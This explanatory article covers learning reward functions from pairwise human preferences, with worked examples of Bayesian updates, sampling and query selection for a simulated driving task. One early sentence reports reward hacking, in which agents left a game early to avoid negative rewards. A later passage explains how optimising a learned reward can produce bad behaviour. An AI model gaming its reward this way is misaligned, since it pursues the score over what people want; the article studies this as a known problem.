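# Learning rewards from pairwise preferences over a few features, and what it costs to scale up

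## The problem: from comparisons to a reward

Preference-based reward learning is a way to learn what a person wants from a machine by asking them to compare its behaviours. The person watches two behaviours, such as two short drives by a simulated car, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses a series of these choices to estimate a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviours the person likes more. A planner, or a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that improves by trial and error), then looks for the behaviour with the highest number. Roboticists use this method to adapt a machine to one user's preferences, and developers of large language models use a much larger version of it.

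### Why learn the reward, and why from comparisons

An engineer could write the reward by hand, which works well for a game with a score. Driving is harder because the engineer has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth one near miss before seeing what an optimiser will do with the formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) drew up eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars, and found near-universal flaws. Optimisation makes such flaws worse because it favours whatever behaviour the formula overrates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of this "reward hacking", including agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

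Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a person's performance of the task instead of starting from a formula. An algorithm searches for a reward under which that performance is close to the best possible. But people often perform well below the best possible, even by their own standards. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that habits and biases also make what people do differ from what they would like done. As an example, Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues, which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, a car that copied its owner perfectly would drive less timidly than the owner wants.

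Another option is to ask people for marks out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The researchers also ran a test without people, fitting one reward model to the true total reward of each clip and another to comparisons computed from those totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robot control, but neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari games. The researchers attribute the robot result to rewards that vary a lot in size, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. This test is evidence about what a learning algorithm can fit easily, while the claim about human consistency rests on the researchers' experience with their raters.

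However, an answer of "A" or "B" carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration supplies an action for every moment of the task. Bıyık concludes that a robot may need an enormous number of comparisons to learn a useful reward, and that it therefore helps to choose the questions carefully.

### A car, four features and one question

A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions. It is the behaviour that a person watches and judges. For a simulated car sharing the road with one other car, the state consists of both cars' positions, headings and speeds, and an action is a setting of the steering and the accelerator.

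A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. For the driving task, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use four: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other car. The list of all four values is φ(ξ). The reward is their weighted sum,

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ) + w₄φ₄(ξ),

where the reward weights w record how much each feature counts for this particular person. Learning the reward means finding four numbers.

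In each query, the person says whether they prefer trajectory A or trajectory B. Suppose the other car is cutting in. In A the car holds its speed and passes close by; in B it brakes and leaves a gap. The table uses feature formulas from *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same kind of driving scene and defines each feature so that higher is better. The totals over ten time steps are invented for illustration.

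| Feature | Value at each time step | Total for A | Total for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane position | exp(−d²), with d the distance to the nearest lane centre | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | −(v − 1)², with 1 the desired speed | −0.2 | −3.0 | 2.8 |
| Heading | sin θ, with θ = 90° straight down the road | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Distance to the other car | −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), with Δx the gap across the road and Δy the gap along it | −6.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

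(The lane formula as Katz and colleagues print it lacks the minus sign, which looks like a slip, since the value would then rise as the car strayed from its lane.)

The last column is the feature difference, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), which is all a linear model uses from a query. Two pairs of clips that look quite different on screen are equivalent queries for this model if they have the same ψ. In the example, ψ is zero for lane position and heading, so the answer gives no information about how much the person cares about either.

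A perfectly consistent person prefers A exactly when w·ψ is positive. Real people slip, and they slip more often when the options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(person picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of preferring either option is one half. As the gap widens, the probability of preferring the option with the higher reward approaches one. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate each player's chance of winning.

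A cautious driver might have weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8), in the order of the table. Then w·ψ = 0.4 × 2.8 − 0.8 × 4.0 = −2.08, and the model gives an 11% chance that this driver picks A. A driver in a hurry, with the weights on speed and distance swapped, has w·ψ = 0.64 and picks A about 65% of the time.

Doubling all the weights doesn't change which option either driver prefers, but it makes their answers more consistent. The cautious driver's chance of picking B rises from 89% to 98%. The direction of w therefore represents the person's preferences, and its length represents how consistently they act on them. Biyik and colleagues restrict w to length one or less, since rescaling it leaves the preferences unchanged. In simulation, they measure success by the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. This score ignores length and equals 1 when the directions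 match exactly.

A linear reward can use nonlinear features. In the table, the speed feature is quadratic and the distance feature is a bell-shaped bump, and a designer may use any function of the whole trajectory as a feature. But the model can only combine features by adding them up, so if a driver minds being close to other cars only at high speed, someone has to write a feature for that.

### Four steps, repeated

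With these pieces in place, learning is a loop.

1. Hold a belief. The system keeps a probability distribution over w instead of a single best guess. Before the first answer Katz and colleagues spread the probability evenly over all the weights they allow.
2. Choose a query. An acquisition function scores candidate pairs of trajectories by how useful the answer is likely to be, and the system shows the person the pair with the best score. In the driving task both trajectories start from the same state, so that the person compares like with like.
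3. Get an answer, A or B.
4. Update the belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability of the observed answer under that w, then rescales so that the total is one. The new belief goes back into step 1.

Suppose the system has only two candidates, the cautious driver and the hurried one, at even odds. The person picks B. The cautious weights gave that answer a probability of 0.89 and the hurried weights 0.35, so the belief in the cautious driver rises from 50% to 72%. If the two drives had differed only in lane position, both candidates would have given each answer the same probability, because they put the same weight on that feature. The belief would not have changed, even though the person would have spent just as long watching the clips. This is why researchers focus so much on step 2.

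For this loop, Bıyık also assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and on w, not on earlier queries. This assumption fails if someone changes their mind halfway through, or judges a mediocre drive kindly because the last one ended in a crash.

Checking the result is simple in simulation, where the experimenter picks the true weights, computes the answers from them and measures the alignment score at the end. A real person's true weights are unknown, so experimenters must use an indirect measure, such as how well the learned reward predicts answers that weren't used to learn it.

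### Two directions from 2017

Market researchers worked on nearly the same problem before roboticists did. In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents pick one of two or more product profiles, and the analyst infers how much each attribute contributes to a product's appeal. These contributions, which marketers call "partworths", play the role of w. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester adapted the questions to each respondent's earlier answers, choosing them to quickly shrink the set of partworths consistent with those answers. They applied the method to the design of executive education programmes, where 354 people answered online questions, each offering four profiles.

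That version treated every answer as correct, so one careless click could permanently rule out the right partworths. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* fixed this by modeling response error and by letting the analyst start from an informative prior instead of a uniform one. By then, the method included most of the four-step loop.

Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The early systems were small. In follow-up work, Akrour's group assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features and handled continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom. Wilson and colleagues applied Bayesian inference to comparisons of trajectories in 2012, but the answers in their experiments came from their own statistical model rather than people.

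Two papers from 2017 set the directions that later work has followed. In one of them, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) kept the short list of weights and the Bayesian belief, but asked people to compare trajectories. Trajectories are harder to generate than product profiles, in which a marketer can put any price next to any colour. They have to obey the physics of the car, in a scene where other cars or people are also moving, and there is a continuum of them to choose from. The algorithm creates each query by searching over the control inputs for a pair of physically possible trajectories that make a good question. Its acquisition function, volume removal, favours queries expected to eliminate as much as possible of the remaining range of weights. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs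 to converge.

They tested their method in simulated driving, where it reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them. They then ran a study with human users. Katz and colleagues report that the participants ended up with similar reward functions.

That last result may mean that people broadly agree about how a car should behave in such a scene, or that they differ in ways the features could not capture, as Katz and colleagues suspect. In a later study by Biyik and colleagues, ten people each answered 150 driving queries, and their weights again came out close together, apart from two participants. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other counted some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. But the experimenters had told everyone to aim for safe and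 efficient driving, which produces some agreement by itself. In a second task, a simulated robot tossed an object towards two baskets, and participants were free to prefer either one. Their learned weights fell into four distinct groups. The method can therefore tell people apart when they want visibly different things, but it is much less clear whether four driving features are enough to distinguish one ordinary driver from another.

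In the same year, Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to compute the reward from raw observations instead of hand-written features, using several hundred to several thousand human comparisons per task.

The two approaches differ in the number of unknowns. With four weights, a computer can keep a full probability distribution, work out which question to ask next, and print a result that a person can read. Bıyık notes that Bayesian learning of this kind becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and neural networks have a great many. But somebody has to write the four features. None of them measures how gently the car brakes, so a passenger who cares mostly about that could answer any number of queries without the reward reflecting it.

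## Updating the belief after each answer

A belief about four weights is a probability distribution over points in a four-dimensional space. Updating the belief at any one point after an answer takes little more than a multiplication. But the space contains infinitely many points, so in practice the system has to approximate the distribution.

### The starting distribution

Before the first answer, the usual choice is a uniform distribution over the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length one or less. Some limit on length is necessary because a uniform distribution over all possible weights would have to spread a total probability of one over an infinite volume. The limit can't come from the answers either. If a person's answers all agree with some weight vector w, making w longer always makes every answer more probable, so the best-fitting weights would be infinitely long.

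Limiting w to length one or less also caps the probability of either answer, because w·ψ can't exceed the length of ψ. For a query with ψ = (2, −1), that length is 2.24, so no allowed w gives either answer a probability above about 90%. If an engineer makes the features ten times larger, the same limit allows for people who almost never make mistakes. The scale of the features is therefore a hidden assumption about how often people err. In four dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies beyond length 0.84, so a uniform prior already favors fairly consistent people.

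### One update by hand

Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance to the other car, and only four candidates for w, each with a probability of 0.25. In the first query ψ = (2, −1), so drive A scores two units higher on speed and one unit lower on distance. The person picks A. In symbols, Bayes' rule is

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w),

where p(answer | w) is called the likelihood.

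| Candidate w | w·ψ | Likelihood of answer A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2.13 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The four likelihoods add up to 2.71, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The answer counts mostly against (0, 1), a person who cares only about distance. The most probable candidate is now (0.71, −0.71), a person who likes both speed and being close to other cars. Such a driver would be unusual, but A was both faster and closer, so the answer can't show which of the two the person liked.

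A second query can. Suppose ψ = (1, 2), so that A is better on both features, and the person picks A again. The posterior becomes 0.36, 0.13, 0.34 and 0.17, in the order of the table. The probability of the odd driver has halved, and that of the distance-only driver has recovered slightly. No candidate's probability ever reaches zero, because the logistic model gives every answer some probability under every w. Later answers can therefore make up for a careless click, which was impossible in the earliest version of the market researchers' method. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because the update is only multiplication.

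A planner needs one reward function rather than a distribution over them. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the trajectory with the highest expected reward is the one that scores highest under the average weights, here about (0.72, 0.25).

### Sampling from the posterior

When the weights can lie anywhere in the ball, rather than at one of four candidates, the posterior after n answers is proportional to a product of n logistic curves inside the ball and is zero outside it. Normalizing it requires an integral that has no formula. A computer could evaluate the product on a grid, but with 100 values per weight, four weights would require 100 million grid points.

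Biyik and colleagues instead draw a sample with a Metropolis algorithm. The sampler starts at a point w and proposes a random step to w′. It computes the ratio of the unnormalised posterior at w′ to that at w, in which the unknown total cancels. If the ratio is one or more, the sampler moves to w′. If the ratio is less than one, the sampler moves with that probability and otherwise stays at w. Either way, it records its position and repeats. In the long run, the share of recorded points in each region matches the posterior probability of that region.

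After the first answer in the example, a step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has a ratio of 0.27/0.88, so the sampler accepts it about 31% of the time. It always accepts a step from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). It never accepts a step out of the ball, because the prior is zero there. Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive version that fits the size and direction of the proposed steps to the points recorded so far.

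The recorded points then serve as the belief. Averaging them gives the mean weights, and averaging the choice model's predictions over them gives the probability that the person will pick A in a new query. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) describe this representation as widely used and built it into *APReL*, a software library for active preference-based learning. The drawback is that the sampler has to run again after every answer.

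To speed it up, Biyik and colleagues replace the logistic likelihood with a simpler function,

min(1, exp(I w·ψ)),

where I is +1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B. This function is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. A product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the posterior has a single peak (or one flat top) however many answers come in, and the sampler can't get stuck on a minor peak. Sadigh and colleagues had already used a log-concave distribution over weights in 2017. The logistic function is log-concave too, however, so the replacement's real advantage is that it is easier to compute. Its logarithm is zero when w predicts the answer and a straight line when it doesn't.

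The replacement loses some information. In the example, it gives a posterior of 0.11 for (0, 1) and 0.30 for each of the other three candidates. Those three all predicted the answer, and the function ignores how confidently they did so. The replacement also isn't a true probability, because when two options are equally good, each answer gets a value of 1 and the two add up to 2. For a single answer, the replacement is never more than twice the logistic value, but the discrepancies multiply as answers accumulate.

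### Starting from a demonstration

A uniform prior makes the early questions inefficient. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that active methods take a long time to find the rough region of the true weights, but then refine the estimate quickly. Their method, DemPref, first asks the person to demonstrate the task and builds the prior from that demonstration.

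DemPref assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories they consider better:

P(demonstration | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(demonstration)).

The coefficient β measures how closely a person's performance follows their preferences, and at β = 0 a demonstration provides no information about them. Multiplying this expression by the uniform distribution over the ball gives the prior for the first query. Each further demonstration contributes another factor of the same form.

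A full probability would divide this formula by the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every trajectory the person could have produced. Palan and colleagues leave that sum out of the update, even though it depends on w. The belief therefore shifts towards weights that match the demonstration's raw feature values, even when every other trajectory has the same values. In the driving example with four features, both drives scored 10 on lane position, so demonstrating either would raise the weight on lane position without giving any evidence that the person cares about it. Subtracting the features of an average trajectory first would reduce the problem.

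The method worked well in simulation. Palan and colleagues tested it on driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm, with eight runs per condition. One demonstration and ten queries gave the same alignment score as 30 queries alone in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in the landing task and, early on, in driving. In the reaching task, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for a robot arm. Each demonstration, good or bad, narrows the belief, so several poor ones produce a confident but wrong belief.

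They also tried keeping the demonstration on screen for the person to rank alongside two new trajectories. The highest-ranked of the three then fills the demonstration's place in the next query. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, ten of these queries achieved what would otherwise have taken far more than 25.

Fifteen people then trained a real seven-jointed Fetch robot to reach for a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 queries, then watched the resulting behaviour in a changed setting. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.0201 for both). They did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting about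 45 seconds for each query.

The other robot often didn't even reach for the goal. Its learned reward weighted avoiding the obstacle so heavily that approaching the goal wasn't worth the risk once the obstacle was closer. The study is good evidence that comparisons can correct errors in a reward learned from demonstrations. But no participant used comparisons alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of queries needed comes only from simulated users.

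Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, argue for collecting the demonstration before asking queries. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but queries are better when the system already knows something. They state a theorem that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. However, their proof compares two whole sequences of queries, while the algorithm picks each query greedily, without looking further ahead. A greedy sequence isn't always the best one, so the argument is secure for a single query and less so for many. In their simulations, demonstrating first was consistently better on four tasks, by a small margin.

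### Rewards that are not weighted sums

All of this assumes that the reward is linear in the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the reward be any reasonably smooth function f of the same features. The belief is now a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions.

A Gaussian process treats the rewards of any finite set of trajectories as jointly normal. Before any answers, every trajectory has an expected reward of zero, and the covariance between two rewards depends on how similar their features are. The main part of the covariance is exp(−θ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by θ. Learning that one drive is good therefore raises the estimates for similar drives and barely changes those for very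 different ones. Adding a constant to the reward function f would leave every answer's probability unchanged, so Bıyık and colleagues fix f at zero for one reference point.

The probit model gives the probability that the person picks A as the normal cumulative distribution function at (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ), where σ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement. This curve is very close to the logistic curve.

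Once answers come in, the exact posterior is no longer normal, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. An optimiser finds the most probable rewards for all the trajectories shown so far. The method then measures how sharply the log posterior curves around that peak, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. The sharper the peak, the less uncertainty remains about the rewards. Another approximation, expectation propagation, is more accurate but slower.

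N answers involve 2N trajectories, so the covariance matrix has 2N rows and 2N columns. The time needed to invert it grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the number of answers makes the inversion take eight times as long. A laptop can easily invert the 400 by 400 matrix for 200 answers, but 20,000 answers would require a million times as many operations. In the linear model, by contrast, evaluating the posterior at one point takes time proportional to N.

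The researchers compared the Gaussian process with a linear model in simulated driving and in a task where a robot tosses an object into a basket. They used up to 200 queries, chosen actively for both models. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better. When the reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot with ten features taken directly from its states and actions. With a linear true reward, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model on this task after 200 queries, which they attribute to the larger number of features.

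Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study in 2020 in which ten people taught a robot a version of mini-golf. Each participant secretly assigned scores to eight targets, and the only features were the speed and angle of the shot. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the participant's answers to new queries, compared with 62% for the linear model. On a nine-point scale, participants rated the Gaussian process's final shots at 6.9 and the linear model's at 3.4. The task was hard for the linear model because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can never favour a target in the middle. An engineer who knew the layout could have given the linear model the distance to each target as a feature, but the robot had no information about where the targets were.

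### How people choose

Each of these updates is only as good as its model of how people answer. The basic model forces a choice even between two drives that look the same, and then treats the answer as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues, in their 2021 article, add an "about equal" button and a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can notice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

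with P(B) defined like P(A), the two rewards swapped. At δ = 0 this is the ordinary logistic model. With δ = 1, the value they use throughout, a person facing two equally good drives presses the new button 46% of the time and picks each drive 27% of the time. If one drive is better by two units, the button's share falls to 22%.

In simulation, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. But the simulated users followed the formula exactly, and the human participants who compared query methods in the same article were not given the option. The results therefore show only that the option helps when people behave as the formula assumes.

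Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question a more basic assumption of most methods, that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. For example, one clip might show a car driving at full speed towards a wall and end just before the crash. In another, a car already heading for the wall swerves and only scrapes it. The first car has the higher total because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second clip.

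Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards. Say that a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts at V = 0, collects nothing and ends at V = −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at V = −5, loses 5 and ends at V = 0, so its regret is zero. The probability of each answer is then a logistic function of the difference in regret.

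They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, and that answers based on total reward sometimes are not. One of their counterexamples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers are the same whether the prize is 11 or 9.

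Tasks that end when the robot reaches a goal provide another counterexample. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 leaves every comparison between clips of equal length unchanged, but the robot would then avoid the goal forever instead of hurrying to it.

To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. On held-out answers, the prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, but neither predicted individual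 answers well.

The difference had more effect on the learned behaviour. With large sets of answers, both models led to near-optimal play, but with sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. This was despite the researchers choosing some of the pairs purely to help the total-reward model, which had performed worse than random play without them.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the driving task with its four weights. The participants knew the payoffs because the experimenters had taught them, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good play. The two models coincide when actions have predictable results and both clips begin in the same state and run until the task is over. The driving clips in each query begin in the same state but stop mid-drive, so their end states can still influence a viewer. A designer could add a feature for the danger at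 the end of the clip. Using regret itself would take a lot of computation because V depends on w, so the sampler would have to solve a planning problem, at least approximately, for every point it visits. The ordinary model only requires computing w·ψ.

### Measuring what the system has learned

In simulation, researchers usually track progress with the alignment score,

α = (ŵ·w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖),

where ŵ stands for the learned weights and w for the true ones. The score runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues compute it for every sampled w and report the average, which gives a lower figure than scoring the average weights. In the four-candidate example, if the true weights are (1, 0), the average score after two answers is 0.72, while the average weights score 0.94. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the authors computed them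 in the same way.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, object that even a high alignment score may be a poor guide to how the robot will behave. In their example, a vehicle plans a curved path, with one feature for length and another for jerkiness, and the user weights both equally, at (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the best path is worth −5.84 to the user, and the two estimates lead to paths worth −5.92 and −6.36. On a second route, the best path is worth −3.39, and the estimates lead to paths worth −3.56 and −3.39, so the estimate that did worse on the first route leads to the best path here.

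The problem arises because the planner picks the best trajectory under the learned weights, and a small change in those weights can change its choice to a very different trajectory. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any alignment below 1, the loss in true reward has no upper limit. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the learned ones are (0.995, 0.0995), an alignment of 0.995. Given a choice between trajectories with features (0, 0) and (−100, 1100), the planner picks the second, which is worth about +10 under the learned weights but −100 to the user. Multiplying the features by ten makes the loss ten times larger.

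That proof requires features that can grow without limit, but features in a real task are bounded. If both weight vectors have length one, the loss is at most the distance between them multiplied by the largest feature difference between any two available trajectories. The distance is √(2 − 2α), where α is the alignment, so it is 0.14 at an alignment of 0.99 and 0.32 at 0.95. High alignment therefore limits the loss in any particular task, but it has to be very high for the limit to be useful.

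Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how often the problem arises in path planning, simulated driving and a drink-serving robot arm. They drew 100 random weight vectors, chose some at random as users' true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates for each user. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 pairings of a user with a planning problem. The average correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. For some users and routes, an estimate with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the achievable reward (on a normalised scale), while for others almost any estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal. The estimates were drawn at random, not learned, so the correlations don't show how misleading published learning curves are.

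The reward a robot collects depends on the situation in which it is tested, so measuring that reward directly is only a partial solution. The average correlation between reward in one situation and reward in another was 0.44 for path planning and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for the serving arm. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several situations, perhaps chosen to be difficult.

Both measures require the true weights, so neither works for real people. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) therefore also uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learned model assigns to a person's actual answers. This number doesn't directly show whether behaviour is good or bad, and it is more useful for ranking methods. Prediction accuracy has a similar weakness. In the mini-golf study, a Gaussian process trained on random queries and the linear model each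 predicted 62% of answers correctly, but participants rated the Gaussian process's shots 5.1 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4.

Some researchers have since pursued a different goal. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) does not try to distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour, for instance those that rank trajectories in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories with those that a reward function implies.

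The difficulty extends beyond short lists of weights. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough expected test error guarantees near-optimal behaviour. But for any fixed level of error, a learned reward can meet that level on some realistic datasets and still lead to bad behaviour once a system optimises it. This happens mainly because optimisation leads to trajectories unlike those in the data, and the test error gives little information about the reward's accuracy on these new trajectories.

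## Choosing the next question

Before each question, the system may have to rank half a million pairs of trajectories without knowing how the person would answer any of them. It ranks them using an acquisition function. Below, p_A is the probability that the person will pick trajectory A, averaged over the sampled weights, and p_B = 1 − p_A.

### Volume removal

After an answer, and before Bayes' rule rescales the belief, the total probability has dropped below one. Answer A leaves p_A of the original mass and removes 1 − p_A. This removed mass is the "volume" that Sadigh and colleagues set out to maximise in 2017. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, state the criterion cautiously: choose the query with the largest guaranteed removal, min(1 − p_A, 1 − p_B). Later papers use the expected removal,

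p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) = 1 − (p_A² + p_B²),

which is largest when the sum of squares is smallest. Either way, a query gets the top score when both answers are equally likely, as in a guessing game where a good question rules out half of the possibilities.

Ideally, the system would choose each question by considering every possible later answer. Finding such a plan is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. The system instead uses a greedy strategy, picking the best single question each time. For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that if the greedy system asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For example, asking three times as many questions guarantees about 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes. The proof doesn't account for errors from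 sampling the weights or searching for the best query.

The guarantee depends on a form of diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that a greedy strategy is competitive with the best one whenever the expected benefit of each question can only fall as answers come in. Volume removal has this property. If m_A and m_B are the unnormalised mass that would survive each answer, the expected removal is 2m_A·m_B / (m_A + m_B). Every further answer shrinks the mass at every w, which lowers both m_A and m_B and therefore the expected removal.

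### Two identical trajectories

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a useless question. Suppose that a query offers K trajectories. The K answer probabilities add up to one, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the answers are equally likely. If the K trajectories are identical, every answer has probability 1/K whatever the person wants. No query can score higher, yet the answer gives no information about w. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over w, while the formula averages first, but the bound holds in both cases.)

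The flaw also makes the greedy guarantee much less useful. Each answer to an identical pair halves the unnormalised mass at every w. Ten such answers remove 99.9% of the volume, but after rescaling the belief is the same as at the start. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 article that the bound "does not say much about the learning performance".

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues credit the search algorithm, which tends to stop at a local optimum that is more informative than the global one. The simplified likelihood min(1, exp(I w·ψ)) may also have helped. It assigns 1 to both answers to an identical pair, so neither answer removes any volume, and the pair gets the lowest possible score if the search uses this likelihood too. The proof that an identical pair is optimal requires answer probabilities that add up to one, so it applies to the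 exact logistic model but not to this simplification. Adding an "about equal" button also stops the identical pair from being optimal, because its three answers are no longer equally likely.

Even when the two trajectories differ, the question can be too hard to answer. Suppose a household robot needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but the person can't see the difference. A choice between 3 and 7 has the same midpoint and is much easier. Volume removal doesn't favour the easier question, because its criterion is only how evenly the answers are split overall.

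### Information gain

The alternative that Bıyık and colleagues proposed measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is 90% predictable has about 0.47. Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about w:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)],

where q is the answer. The same quantity equals

I(w; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | w)],

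which is easier to compute because it involves only the probabilities of A and B. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be if the system knew w exactly. A good question is therefore one where the system can't predict the answer but the person can answer confidently.

With M sampled weights, the formula becomes

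I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) · log₂(P(q | w) / p_q).

The ratio compares the probability of an answer under a particular w with its average probability. If the probability of each answer is the same under every w, all the ratios are 1, their logarithms are zero, and the query's score is zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The four candidate weights from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), show the difference. Each starts with a probability of 0.25.

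| Feature difference ψ | Sum of squares (lower is better) | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical pair | 0.5000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.5634 | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.213 |
| (4, −8) | 0.5002 | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.888 |

Volume removal ranks the identical pair first, while information gain ranks it last. Volume removal thus places the identical pair above (4, −8), a nearly ideal question to which two of the candidates would almost certainly answer A and the other two B.

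The scores change after every answer. At the start, the query (2, −1) scores 0.21 bits and (1, 2) scores 0.18. If the person answers A to the first, its score falls to 0.13 bits, while (1, 2) stays at 0.18. The system therefore moves to a different question without needing a rule against repetition.

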